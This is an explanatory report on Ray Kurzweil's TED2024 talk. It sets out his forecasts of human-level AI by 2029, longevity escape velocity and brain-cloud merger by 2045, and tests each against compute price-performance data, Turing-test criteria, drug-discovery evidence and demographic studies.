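# Ray Kurzweil's TED2024 talk on six decades of AI and what comes next

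## What did Kurzweil say at TED2024?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, gave a short talk titled *The last 6 decades of AI — and what comes next* at TED2024 in April. He described what people thought of AI when he entered the field in 1962. He also repeated his long-held predictions that AI will reach human level by 2029 and that human and machine intelligence will merge by 2045. Between those dates, he predicted, medical advances will keep people's remaining life expectancy from shrinking as they age.

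TED held the conference in Vancouver from 15 to 19 April under the title "The Brave and the Brilliant" (TED, 2024). The podcast TED Talks Daily released Kurzweil's talk on 26 June 2024, one day after the date that Singularity, the education company he co-founded, had announced for his new book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The episode runs 13 minutes 46 seconds, while the Australian air force, which recommends the talk to its personnel, lists it at 12 minutes. An undated copy of TED's page for the talk shows 800,199 views.

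### The speaker and two of his terms

Kurzweil was 76 when he gave the talk. He started in AI at 14, six years after the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College where the field got its name. Marvin Minsky, who helped organize the conference, mentored him for 50 years. Kurzweil made his reputation with machines that read text aloud. NPR's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025) dates his text-to-speech work to 1976 and his first music synthesizer to 1983.

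In an October 2024 interview, reproduced in the transcript collection *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), Kurzweil recalled that he came to Google after asking its co-founder Larry Page to invest in a two-week-old company. Page offered to buy it instead. At the time of the TED talk, Kurzweil was a Principal Researcher and "AI Visionary" at Google.

Throughout the talk, Kurzweil refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches human ability across all intellectual fields. In the October 2024 interview, he explained that the machine must equal or beat whatever any human can do, not just match a typical person.

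The other term, the Singularity, is used less consistently. The trade site NAB Amplify credits the word to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Many writers use it for a runaway process in which machines keep improving themselves, but Kurzweil uses it for the merger of human and machine intelligence. According to the description of his March 2024 session at the South by Southwest festival, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, people will have connected their brains directly to the cloud (remote computers reached over a network) by 2045 and will be a million times more intelligent as a result.

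### From 1962 to AGI in 2029

Kurzweil began by saying that he had been involved with AI for 61 years, "which is a record". When he told people in the early 1960s that he worked on AI, they asked him what it was. Computer scientists had heard of it, but most thought it would take a century or more, or would never happen. But some of the people who had gone to Dartmouth, including Minsky, thought a machine could reach human intelligence in about one semester. Kurzweil expected it to take decades but to happen within their lifetimes, and he and Minsky had their first argument over this.

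He then turned to anatomy, on which his later forecasts depend. Humans, he said, are the only species that makes tools which enhance its own intelligence. He credited the thumb rather than brain size, since elephants and whales have larger brains. A person can look at a tree, imagine making something from its branches, and then do it. A monkey's thumb sits too far down the hand to grip with much force, so a monkey can make a first generation of tools but cannot use them to make a second. Humans can, and Kurzweil described a continuous progression from the first hominid's primitive tool to GPT-4 and Gemini, the language models that OpenAI and Google were then offering.

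Kurzweil said that nearly everyone in the hall carried a smartphone, which connects to the cloud and makes its owner smarter. He said the Singularity will bring that same connection inside the mind.

Kurzweil then showed a chart he has kept for some 45 years. It plots the price-performance of computing, measured as the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the value by a fixed amount and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. A 1939 machine sits at the lower left, at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar. Kurzweil gave 130 billion for a recent Google computer and half a trillion for a new Nvidia chip, and put the total increase at 75 quadrillion-fold. He said nobody had directed the growth to follow that line, and for the first 40 years nobody knew that it did. He credited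 this growth with the arrival of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. He said these models had worked poorly three years before the talk and had begun to work a year later.

Kurzweil has used this chart for years. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he began the curve with the 1890 American census, the first to use electromechanical equipment. He also said that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of components on a chip, was only the latest of five technologies to sustain the curve.

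Kurzweil then turned from the chart to his best-known forecast. When asked in 1999 when AGI would arrive, he assumed that the line on the chart would continue, estimated that AGI would need about a trillion calculations per second, and predicted 2029. He said Stanford then called an international conference on the prediction, where hundreds of AI scientists agreed that AGI would happen but thought it would take 100 years. Some of the same people, he said, now expect it very soon. He mentioned Elon Musk's estimate of two years, which he called "not an unreasonable position", and others of three or four, but said he was "sticking with five years".

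He then advertised the book and told the audience that its 50 or so graphs show AI "is going to take over everything". He seems to have meant every field of activity, with no threat implied, because he went straight on to prosperity. He said that people make ten times as much in constant dollars as they did a century ago, and that every technology advances as people use the latest thing they have made to make the next. His law of accelerating returns holds that this process makes progress exponential. It extends his thumb argument to whole economies.

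### Medicine, ageing and energy

Medicine was his main example of what this will bring. According to Video Highlight's *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, a machine-written outline of the talk, he first acknowledged that some AI experts worry about the risks, then turned to the benefits. He said AI can be creative by trying far more possibilities than a team of people could and picking out the ones that work. He cited Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, saying that a computer simulated billions of sequences of mRNA, the molecule that carries instructions for building a protein, and had the vaccine in two days. He also pointed to promising cancer cures and to rapid progress on protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape, which researchers need to know to design a drug that acts on it.

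According to a Leiden student's blog post on the talk, *Ray Kurzweil and Our Bright Future*, Kurzweil also expected AI to simulate medical trials. That would be a large step beyond finding candidate drugs, because human trials take up much of the time between a discovery and a treatment.

All this led to what he calls longevity escape velocity, the point where a person's remaining life expectancy stops shrinking. Living through a year uses up a year of life expectancy, but medical advances during that year restore some of it. "So you lose a year, you get back four months," Kurzweil said, as quoted by NPR, which makes the net loss eight months for now. If medical progress speeds up, people will get back more each year, and they will reach escape velocity when they get back all twelve months.

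Kurzweil qualified the four-month figure when he gave a very similar talk in Barcelona in March 2025, saying that people who are diligent about health care and nutrition can get back "as much as" four months. In an essay for *The Economist*, which NAB Amplify quotes, he put the current gain for the average American or Briton much lower, at six to seven weeks of life expectancy a year.

Accounts of the talk differ on when people will get back a full year of life for every year they live. In Video Highlight's account, people will gain more time than they lose by the early 2030s. In the Leiden post, Kurzweil says that by 2035 they will get back more than a year for every year they live, "so you'll go back in time, which is cool". He probably gave both dates, the early 2030s for getting back a full year and 2035 for getting back more. He made a similar prediction in Barcelona, with a full year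 back by 2032 and more than a year after that. The *Economist* essay gives a range of 2029 to 2035, again for people with healthy habits who use new therapies. Kurzweil told NPR that he does not guarantee immortality, and in Barcelona he pointed out that a person who has stopped ageing can still die in an accident.

Kurzweil said at TED that AI-driven technology will keep resources from running out as more people live longer, chiefly by making better use of sunlight. In Barcelona, he said that the Earth receives 10,000 times as much energy from the sun as people need, and that the cost of solar cells per watt has fallen by 99.7% since 1975. He expected solar power to dominate within a decade, helped by designs and materials that AI finds.

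### The 2030s and 2045

In the last part of the talk, Kurzweil extended the smartphone comparison. He said that in the 2030s nanobots, hypothetical robots of microscopic or molecular size, will connect human brains to the cloud much as phones do now. He had made similar predictions before. According to Press and Appearances' *The hierarchy in your brain* (2014), he predicted at TED's 2014 conference that in 20 years nanobots would enter the brain through the capillaries, its finest blood vessels, and link it to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud. This would be an artificial counterpart of the outer layer of the brain, which handles language and abstract thought. TED's summary of his talk *The accelerating power of technology* (2005) describes nanobots operating people's consciousness by the 2020s.

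In the October 2024 interview, Kurzweil said that looking something up on a phone takes five or ten seconds, whereas one's own thoughts simply appear. He expects information from computers connected to the brain to appear the way thoughts do, so people will not know whether an idea came from their biological neurons or from the computers.

Kurzweil predicts that by 2045 the connection will have expanded human intelligence a millionfold. In October 2024, the interviewer asked him why that would take 16 years from the arrival of AGI, given how fast he thinks everything is moving. Kurzweil replied that human-level machines in the 2030s will be remarkable but will amount to having more humans around, while the Singularity requires people themselves to change. He borrows the word from physics, where no information comes out of a singularity, because he thinks nobody today can say what a mind a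 million times more capable would be like. He also said that intelligence will grow exponentially rather than explode in a moment, though exponential growth eventually seems almost as sudden.

Even so, he closed by describing such minds. He said people will be "funnier, sexier, smarter, more creative, free from biological limitations". They will choose their appearance, speak every language and visualise objects in 11 dimensions. Their consciousness will expand in ways people can barely imagine now, and they will have extra years to enjoy a richer culture. He had used the opening of this list before. The critical book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a version in which people will be funnier, sexier and "better at music".

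### The conversation with Chris Anderson

There is no record that Chris Anderson, then the head of TED, interviewed Kurzweil onstage after the 2024 talk. Video Highlight's outline of the video stops with the Singularity. ACE (2024), describing a Dutch screening that April of talks from the conference, mentions no interview either. (The same programme included Kurzweil's daughter Amy, who had built a chatbot from the archives of her late grandfather.)

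The documented conversation between the two men took place six years earlier, at TED2018. TED released it on 4 December 2018 as a 38-minute podcast episode, *Ray Kurzweil on what the future holds next* (2018). In it, Kurzweil also forecast when computers would understand language as well as people do. That ability is central to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it cannot tell it from a person.

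Kurzweil also talked about ageing at that conference, and the date he gave was different. *TED*, a blog post by Andrew Tobias (2018) from the week of the event, describes 80 minutes with Kurzweil but doesn't say whether this was the Anderson session. According to Tobias, Kurzweil had said ten years earlier that life expectancy would be rising by more than a year per year by 2022. He now admitted that he had been a little optimistic and moved this point, known as longevity escape velocity, to 2029. His AGI forecast has not changed since 1999, but his longevity forecast had already slipped by seven years before TED2024, where he moved it again.

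Kurzweil took questions after the Barcelona talk. The first was why he was so sure that a superintelligent AI would not turn hostile, a subject he had barely touched at TED. He answered that he was "not totally optimistic", since people can abuse the technology and powerful states could use it for control. But he said that people had feared earlier breakthroughs too, and life expectancy had still risen from 35 in 1800 to nearly 80. Asked again whether humans might lose control of such systems, he said that more powerful ways of dealing with problems arrive along with the problems.

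## Does the growth of computing power support his date for human-level AI?

The growth of computing power only loosely supports Kurzweil's date of 2029. For more than 80 years, computing has become cheaper at about the pace he describes. But on his own chart, computing reaches the threshold he gave at TED years before 2029. Algorithms and spending, which the chart leaves out, have also contributed a great deal to recent AI.

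### The law and the chart

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil applies the law of accelerating returns to information technologies, which keep getting cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Chip designers, for example, use computers built with the previous generation of chips. At TED he applied the law to "every single technology", a much broader claim.

Kurzweil's curve runs through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and the integrated circuits that Moore's law describes. He told the Computer History Museum in 2009 that engineers shrank vacuum tubes every year until they could go no further and still keep the vacuum, and that transistors then continued the curve. He expected flat chips to hit a limit around 2020 and three-dimensional molecular circuits to succeed them, but the newest machines on his chart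 still use integrated circuits.

Kurzweil's arithmetic is mostly right. Going from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to half a trillion in 2024 is a 71 quadrillion-fold increase, close to the 75 quadrillion he claimed. That is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every 18 months. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a programmer's review of Kurzweil's book, fits a line to the printed chart and gets 18.4 months. The book's own figure is 16 months, which matches the 11,200-fold gain Kurzweil reports since 2005.

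Kurzweil is less precise in interviews. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he paired the 75 quadrillion figure with a Google machine at 135 billion, but that machine gives only 19 quadrillion. In The Joe Rogan Experience's *Transcript for #2117*, he called the chart "an absolute straight line for 80 years", but the reviewer found a flat stretch from 1978 to 1988. Still, the trend doesn't depend on Kurzweil's choice of machines. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, reports that a separate 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years, or a doubling about every 20 months.

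### What counts as a calculation

At TED, Kurzweil said "per constant dollar" only about the 1939 machine, but the later figures must be per dollar too. The book labels the whole chart that way, and half a trillion calculations per second would be far too slow for an entire chip. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when he spoke, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*.

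A chip can do more operations per second if each number takes up fewer bits, though with less precision. The H100 performs about 495 trillion operations per second in its fast 32-bit mode, 990 trillion at 16 bits and 1,980 trillion at 8 bits. A chart that switches to shorter numbers partway through will therefore show gains that don't come from cheaper or better hardware.

Kurzweil's chart almost certainly counts 8-bit operations for its last machine, Google's TPU v5e, a chip built for AI. The online essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists the chip at 393 trillion 8-bit operations per second and estimates its price at $4,730. That comes to 83 billion operations per second per dollar, so Kurzweil's figure of 130 billion requires both 8-bit counting and a price nearer $3,000. He had to estimate the price himself because Google leased these chips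 rather than selling them.

His figure of half a trillion for the Nvidia chip looks even more generous. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, adjusts for precision by multiplying each chip's operations by the number of bits. By its figures, Nvidia's GB200, which went on sale in late 2024, performs about 135 billion 8-bit operations per second per dollar, or 270 billion at 4 bits. Kurzweil didn't name his chip, but he probably used an advertised speed for very low-precision work.

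Moving from 32 bits to 4 adds roughly three doublings to the trend, which hardly matters on a chart with 56 of them but matters more for recent years. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar at a fixed 32 bits doubles only every 2.1 years. Kurzweil has a fair defence, though, because AI developers do use low-precision arithmetic. Our World in Data counts only 32-bit operations in *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) and warns that real performance may be higher for this reason.

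### From a trillion calculations to 2029

At TED, Kurzweil said AGI would need about a trillion calculations per second, but he didn't say whether he meant in total or per dollar. Neither reading gives his date of 2029. A $1,000 machine passed a trillion in total around 2010, and one more doubling from half a trillion per dollar reaches a trillion by late 2025.

The threshold is also far below his estimates of the brain's computing speed. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he multiplied 100 trillion connections between neurons by 200 calculations per second each to get 2 × 10¹⁶. He used 10¹⁶ in 2005 and cut this to 10¹⁴ in the 2024 book. The table starts from his 2024 figure of half a trillion calculations per second per dollar and assumes it doubles every 18 months.

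| Calculations per second needed | Where the figure comes from | When $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | TED threshold, as a total | about 2010 |
| 10¹⁴ | brain estimate, 2024 book | about 2021 |
| 10¹⁵ | TED threshold, per dollar | late 2025 |
| 10¹⁶ | brain estimate, 2005 book | late 2030 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | brain estimate, 1999 book | about 2032 |

The 2005 estimate comes closest to 2029, but Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2019. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) notes that his own data for 2023 fall short of his 2005 forecast by a factor of about a hundred. His new brain estimate is also lower by a factor of a hundred. He may have good reasons for the cut, but it is convenient for his prediction because it puts the hardware back on schedule.

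His older reasoning was better than the version he gave at TED. His 1999 book predicted that a $4,000 computer would match one brain in 2019 and that $1,000 would buy the power of a thousand brains in 2029. That left about a decade after the hardware caught up to develop the software, which he expected to come from studying the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises his 2005 argument that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and that working models of the brain would follow closely behind.

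Developers built today's large language models by training them on enormous amounts of text, without first working out the brain's methods. Even if Kurzweil turns out to be right about 2029, part of his reasoning will have been wrong.

### Did hundreds of experts say 100 years?

Kurzweil's story about the Stanford conference makes his forecast look more unusual and the experts more wrong. His accounts also vary. He told Rogan that several hundred people came, and Science Friday that about a thousand did. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, he dated the conference to 1999 and said that AI experts polled there gave an average answer of 100 years, with 20% answering "never".

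The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised the closest recorded event, a symposium at Stanford on 1 April 2000 titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?* (Zero Powers, 2000), an announcement forwarded to a mailing list, describes a free public event lasting one afternoon. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* confirms that recent books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec prompted the symposium.

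An audience member described the day in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000). Nine speakers, including Kurzweil, addressed an overflow crowd of 700 to 800. The panel included an astronomer, a magazine editor and a nanotechnologist. Hofstadter admitted he had stacked the panel with people open to the idea of machine minds. The account doesn't mention a poll.

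So Kurzweil is about right on the place and the size of the crowd. But most of the crowd came to listen, and there is no sign that anyone asked them for a date. The "100 years" may come from the title. There could have been a separate conference with a poll in 1999, but his story is too unreliable to use as evidence of what experts thought then.

### What would have to happen by 2029?

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and at TED he gave the same year for AGI. These are different achievements, but he treats them as nearly the same. He argues in his 2024 book that a machine would have to hide its superiority to pass the test, because instant answers to hard maths problems would reveal that it was a machine.

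However, a system could meet one of these standards without meeting the other. It could pass for a person in conversation but fail at much of what people do for a living, or outdo every mathematician but still be easy to recognize as a machine.

The Turing test at least comes with exact terms, because Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules:

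- Three judges each hold a two-hour text conversation with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. That makes 24 hours of interviews.
- At least two of the three judges must take the computer for a human.
- The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The computer has to meet both conditions before the end of 2029. A session has at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass.

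Programs have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. The chatbot Eugene Goostman passed one in 2014, but according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil rejected the result and posted a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot. He expects a long period of dubious claims before a program genuinely passes.

The best-known recent experiment is much stronger but still falls short of the bet's terms. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published it in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.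 But five minutes leaves little time to probe, and the bet gives each judge two hours with every candidate.

### What the chart leaves out

Kurzweil acknowledges that cheap hardware doesn't produce intelligence by itself. In 2009 he said that a machine also needs software and an education. He told Fridman that gains from software multiply the gains from hardware.

He showed Fridman a second chart, on which the computing power used to train leading AI models doubled every six months, a 64-fold increase over three years. With the price-performance of computing doubling every 18 months, the same budget would have bought only four times as much computing power over that period. The other factor of 16 had to come mainly from bigger budgets. Budgets can grow faster than hardware improves, but they can also stop growing, and the price-performance chart doesn't show when that might happen.

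Newer estimates show the same gap. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after correcting for precision. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3, so Kurzweil's 18 months is a little fast but within the range. Performance per dollar barely grew until mid-2024, then rose faster when a new generation of Nvidia chips arrived.

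AI has become cheaper far more quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Better chips cut costs by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Most of the rest must come from better algorithms, better training and more efficient ways of running the models.

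This makes the chart a poor guide to the date, though human-level AI may well arrive earlier than it suggests, because a forecast based only on cheaper chips leaves out most of the improvement. But the 13-fold figure describes the cost of things AI can already do, so it can't show when AI will be able to do the rest.

Kurzweil's record suggests that he is right about the direction of change but expects it too soon. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that, in two reviews of his 1999 predictions, volunteers from the online forum LessWrong judged 42% of those for 2009 true, but only 24% of those for 2019. Many of the predictions that had failed by 2009 had come true by 2020.

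### Quiggin's objection

The economist John Quiggin took the computing trend seriously and dismissed most of the rest. In *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), he asked what happens to an economy when computing becomes a thousand times cheaper over twenty years. Computers might do mostly the same things at almost no cost while the rest of the economy carries on as usual, or digital methods might spread to more and more kinds of work, which would then improve as fast as computers do.

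Quiggin thought this depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning how strongly purchases respond to price. As computing gets cheaper, its share of the economy grows if the elasticity is above one, because people spend more on it in total, and shrinks if it is below one. He thought it was slightly above one, so he didn't rule out extremely fast growth.

He also noted that in weather forecasting, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power. If intelligence works the same way, exponential growth in computing will produce only steady progress toward AGI.

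Quiggin republished the review in October 2026. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he says the part on elasticity is the most relevant to current debates about AI and growth. In the subtitle, he puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power".

A reader had already given the best reply in 2005, in a comment on an earlier version, *The singularity and the knife-edge*. Governments owned a few huge computers in the 1940s, and by 2005 there were computers in cars and phones. The reader argued that computing's share of the economy had grown so fast that the elasticity had to be greater than one. Recent chip sales also suggest an elasticity above one. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold after inflation, from about $4 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025, while the performance each dollar bought rose 2.5-fold. Some of the increase in spending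 came from better AI models and investors' hopes for them, so it overstates the effect of cheaper computing.

The reply is weaker on the weather problem. Algorithms have improved so quickly that developers need much less computing for each step than before, but nobody knows whether that will continue. Quiggin is also right that the law of accelerating returns doesn't hold for the whole economy. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, American productivity grew by 112% from 1950 to 1984 but by only 73% from 1985 to 2019. Kurzweil's chart describes computers well, but it is poor evidence for his claim about every technology.

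### AI and the forecasts in December 2026

AI has advanced greatly since the talk. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. AI is also getting better at AI research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts at choosing experiments for eight research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task.

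But under Kurzweil's strict definition, AI is not AGI if people are still better at even one intellectual skill. Judging research proposals appears to be one such skill. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Elon Musk's two-year forecast for AGI expired in April 2026.

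Kurzweil also overstated how much agreement there was when he told the TED audience that "everybody agrees now, AGI is very soon". A few months before the talk, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, so researchers' forecasts were moving closer to his. The survey also predates most of the progress described here.

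More recent forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions. Many of its users aren't AI experts, though Kurzweil has described them that way. Barnett (2020) asked them about the bet with Kapor in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 their forecast gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. They also gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Their central estimate for when an AI would first pass a long Turing test with well-informed, adversarial judges was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

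## How realistic are the forecasts of longer lives and brains linked to the cloud?

Neither forecast looks realistic by the dates Kurzweil gives. AI is helping researchers find drugs, but people's remaining life expectancy would have to improve several times faster than it does now. Linking brains to the cloud is even further off, because it depends on robots that nobody has built.

### The vaccine that took two days

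At TED, Kurzweil credited a computer search with finding Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine in two days. According to the fact-checking site Gigafact, Moderna did finish the design that quickly, on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

But the most important design decision came from research done years earlier. The vaccine makes the body's own cells produce the coronavirus's spike protein, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. The spike changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and their collaborators had already learned from the related virus that causes MERS that changing two of the protein's building blocks keeps it in the shape it has before fusion. They made the same change to the new spike within a day of seeing the sequence, and didn't need a computer search to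 do so.

After people had chosen the protein, AI helped choose the mRNA sequence that encodes it. Cells read mRNA in three-letter codes, each standing for one building block of a protein, and most building blocks have several codes. An enormous number of mRNA sequences therefore produce exactly the same protein, though some are easier to manufacture or yield more of it. Dave Johnson, Moderna's head of data and AI, told MIT Sloan Management Review that the company's algorithms pick a good sequence when a scientist presses a button. He added that "we didn't build algorithms specifically for COVID".

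Design also took only two days of the eleven months before US regulators authorised the vaccine in December 2020, so a computer that designed it instantly would have saved little time. Moderna's slide presentation *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020) gives 42 days for manufacturing and quality testing, and 63 days to the first injection in a trial led by the NIH. Authorisation followed a trial with about 30,000 volunteers.

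In response, Kurzweil proposes simulating the trials too. He predicts in a book extract, *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (Kurzweil, 2024), that by the end of the 2020s simulators will produce some key safety and efficacy data in hours. In his *Economist* essay, which Bownds (2024) reproduces, he says the work will start with groups of proteins, then move to the parts of a cell, whole cells, tissues, organs and eventually the entire body.

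Researchers are still trying to model whole cells. The Audacious Project's *The human cell is wildly complex. Can AI decode it?* (2026) describes the Arc Institute's project to build a "virtual cell", an AI model trained on a billion experiments that would predict what goes wrong in diseased cells. Even if it works, a trial has to show what a drug does to a whole person over months or years. In 2021, Johnson called it "completely unrealistic" to expect an algorithm to predict from a drug's structure whether it will work in people. AI has improved enormously since then, but a fully simulated trial would have to predict both whether the drug works and what side effects it has.

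### What AlphaFold gives drug developers

Kurzweil's other main example is protein folding. He writes in his essay that scientists had determined the shapes of about 190,000 proteins before 2022, when Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 added more than 200 million. He overstated its accuracy when he told Science Friday that it "got the shape exactly correct". The 200 million shapes are predictions, each with a confidence score. When the database reached that size in 2022, its makers rated about 35% of them as highly accurate and another 45% as good enough for many uses.

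A reliable shape is still useful, because it shows chemists where on a protein a drug might attach and can save them months of laboratory work. But developers also need to know whether blocking that protein would help a patient, whether the drug will reach the right tissue, and what else it will affect. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, mostly because they don't work well enough or turn out to be unsafe, and developers can't determine either from AlphaFold's shapes.

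In the essay, Kurzweil mentions the first drug designed from start to finish by AI, a treatment for a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose of the drug, Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but the trial was too small and short to show that the drug extends lives.

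AI can also design new proteins. In the October 2024 interview in *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil described using AlphaProteo, another DeepMind system, to make a protein that would enter a cell, check whether it could become cancerous and destroy it if so. He said there were "a few steps left" but that AlphaProteo had already done a large part of curing cancer. AlphaProteo designs proteins that bind to a chosen target, but the protein he described would also have to get inside cells, recognise the dangerous ones and spare the rest.

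### How much faster would medicine have to improve?

Kurzweil's longevity forecast starts from two very different figures for current progress, six to seven weeks a year in his essay and four months a year at TED. For the yearly gain to reach twelve months by 2032, the essay's figure would have to grow about eightfold, or about 30% every year, and the TED figure threefold, or about 15% every year.

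By June 2026 he had raised the higher figure. According to the blog post *AI generates youth* (2026), he told a live audience that people now get back about five months a year. That roughly fits steady growth from four months in 2024 to twelve in 2032. Death records showing such a gain would be good evidence for his forecast, but the actual records support the lower figure. American life expectancy rose from 75.4 years in 1990 to 78.8 in 2019, a gain of about six weeks a year. Even over the twentieth century, when clean water, vaccines and antibiotics transformed health, rich countries gained about 30 years, or 3.6 months a year.

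Kurzweil applies the four months to people who are diligent about their health, and such people do live longer than average. But most of that advantage is a one-time gain. A smoker who quits would need some new improvement the next year to gain another four months.

His arithmetic also wrongly assumes that living through a year uses up a full year of remaining life expectancy. The loss is smaller because someone who survives the year has got past that year's risk of dying. According to life tables, an American man of 75 loses only about seven months, so he already "gets back" about five months without any scientific progress.

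Kurzweil gives a better test in the essay, where he says that at escape velocity ageing will no longer raise a person's yearly chance of dying. In adults, that chance doubles roughly every eight years. To cancel the increase, medicine would have to keep cutting the death rate at every adult age by about 8% a year. In rich countries, death rates have typically fallen by 1% to 2% a year in recent decades.

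The best argument for a sudden change is that AI will speed up research. In October 2024, Kurzweil's interviewer quoted a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that powerful AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold. Kurzweil needs only an eightfold increase, so that sounds like enough.

But ten times as many discoveries won't add ten times as many years. Curing every cancer would raise life expectancy by only about three years, because most of the people saved would be old and would soon face heart disease, dementia or something else. Staying at escape velocity would require another gain that large every three years. Kurzweil proposes to get around this by replacing organs as they fail. He said United Therapeutics, whose board meetings he attends, is developing lungs, hearts and kidneys and is only a few years away. Replacement organs could help many people, but their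 brains would still age.

### The dates he has given

Since early 2024, Kurzweil has given several dates for longevity escape velocity. The table draws on his own writing, interviews with StarTalk and BBC Science Focus (*Here's how strange 2050 will be*), and two later reports. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* covers an October 2025 lecture, and Business Today (2026) reported his forecast in June.

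| Date | Where he gave it |
|---|---|
| 2029 | South by Southwest, March 2024, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*; StarTalk interview |
| around 2030 | *The Singularity Is Nearer*, June 2024, in the extract by Kurzweil |
| 2029 to 2035 | *The Economist*, June 2024, reproduced by Bownds; BBC Science Focus interview |
| around 2032 | October 2024 interview and Barcelona talk of March 2025, both in *Ray Kurzweil*; lecture at MIT, October 2025, in MIT News; June 2026, in Business Today |

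These dates are fairly close together, and 2032 falls inside the range in his essay. His older forecasts are the bigger problem, because he once expected to reach this point by 2022. He also said in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that this doesn't seem to have worked.

Even some sympathetic scientists expect longevity escape velocity later than Kurzweil does. His interviewer said in October 2024 that the geneticists George Church and David Sinclair put it in the mid-2030s.

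Kurzweil usually limits the forecast to the most diligent people, which makes it harder to test. A small group whose health had stopped declining might not show up in national statistics, and nobody can measure one person's remaining life expectancy. But if diligent people do reach escape velocity in 2032, a study that follows a large group of them should find that their death rate stops rising with age.

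### The demographers' objection

In 1990 Jay Olshansky, who studies life expectancy, predicted that its rise would slow early in the twenty-first century, as he recalled in TIME (2024). Olshansky, Willcox, Demetrius and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. They used national death records from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, including Japan, Switzerland and Australia, and for Hong Kong and the United States.

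The researchers defined radical life extension as a gain of 0.3 years of life expectancy per year, about the average pace of the twentieth century. Only South Korea and Hong Kong reached that pace, neither sustained it, and gains slowed overall. According to the German magazine sportärztezeitung, they concluded that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to live to 100.

Kurzweil's figure of four months a year is slightly above this threshold. If it applied to whole populations, radical life extension would already have begun, but the researchers found it almost nowhere in those years.

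The researchers also found that deaths had become concentrated in a narrower range of ages, while the maximum lifespan hadn't changed. The physician Peter Attia takes this as further evidence that people are approaching a biological limit. The finding shows that medicine has been better at helping people reach old age than at extending it, but 29 years of records can't establish that the limit is fixed.

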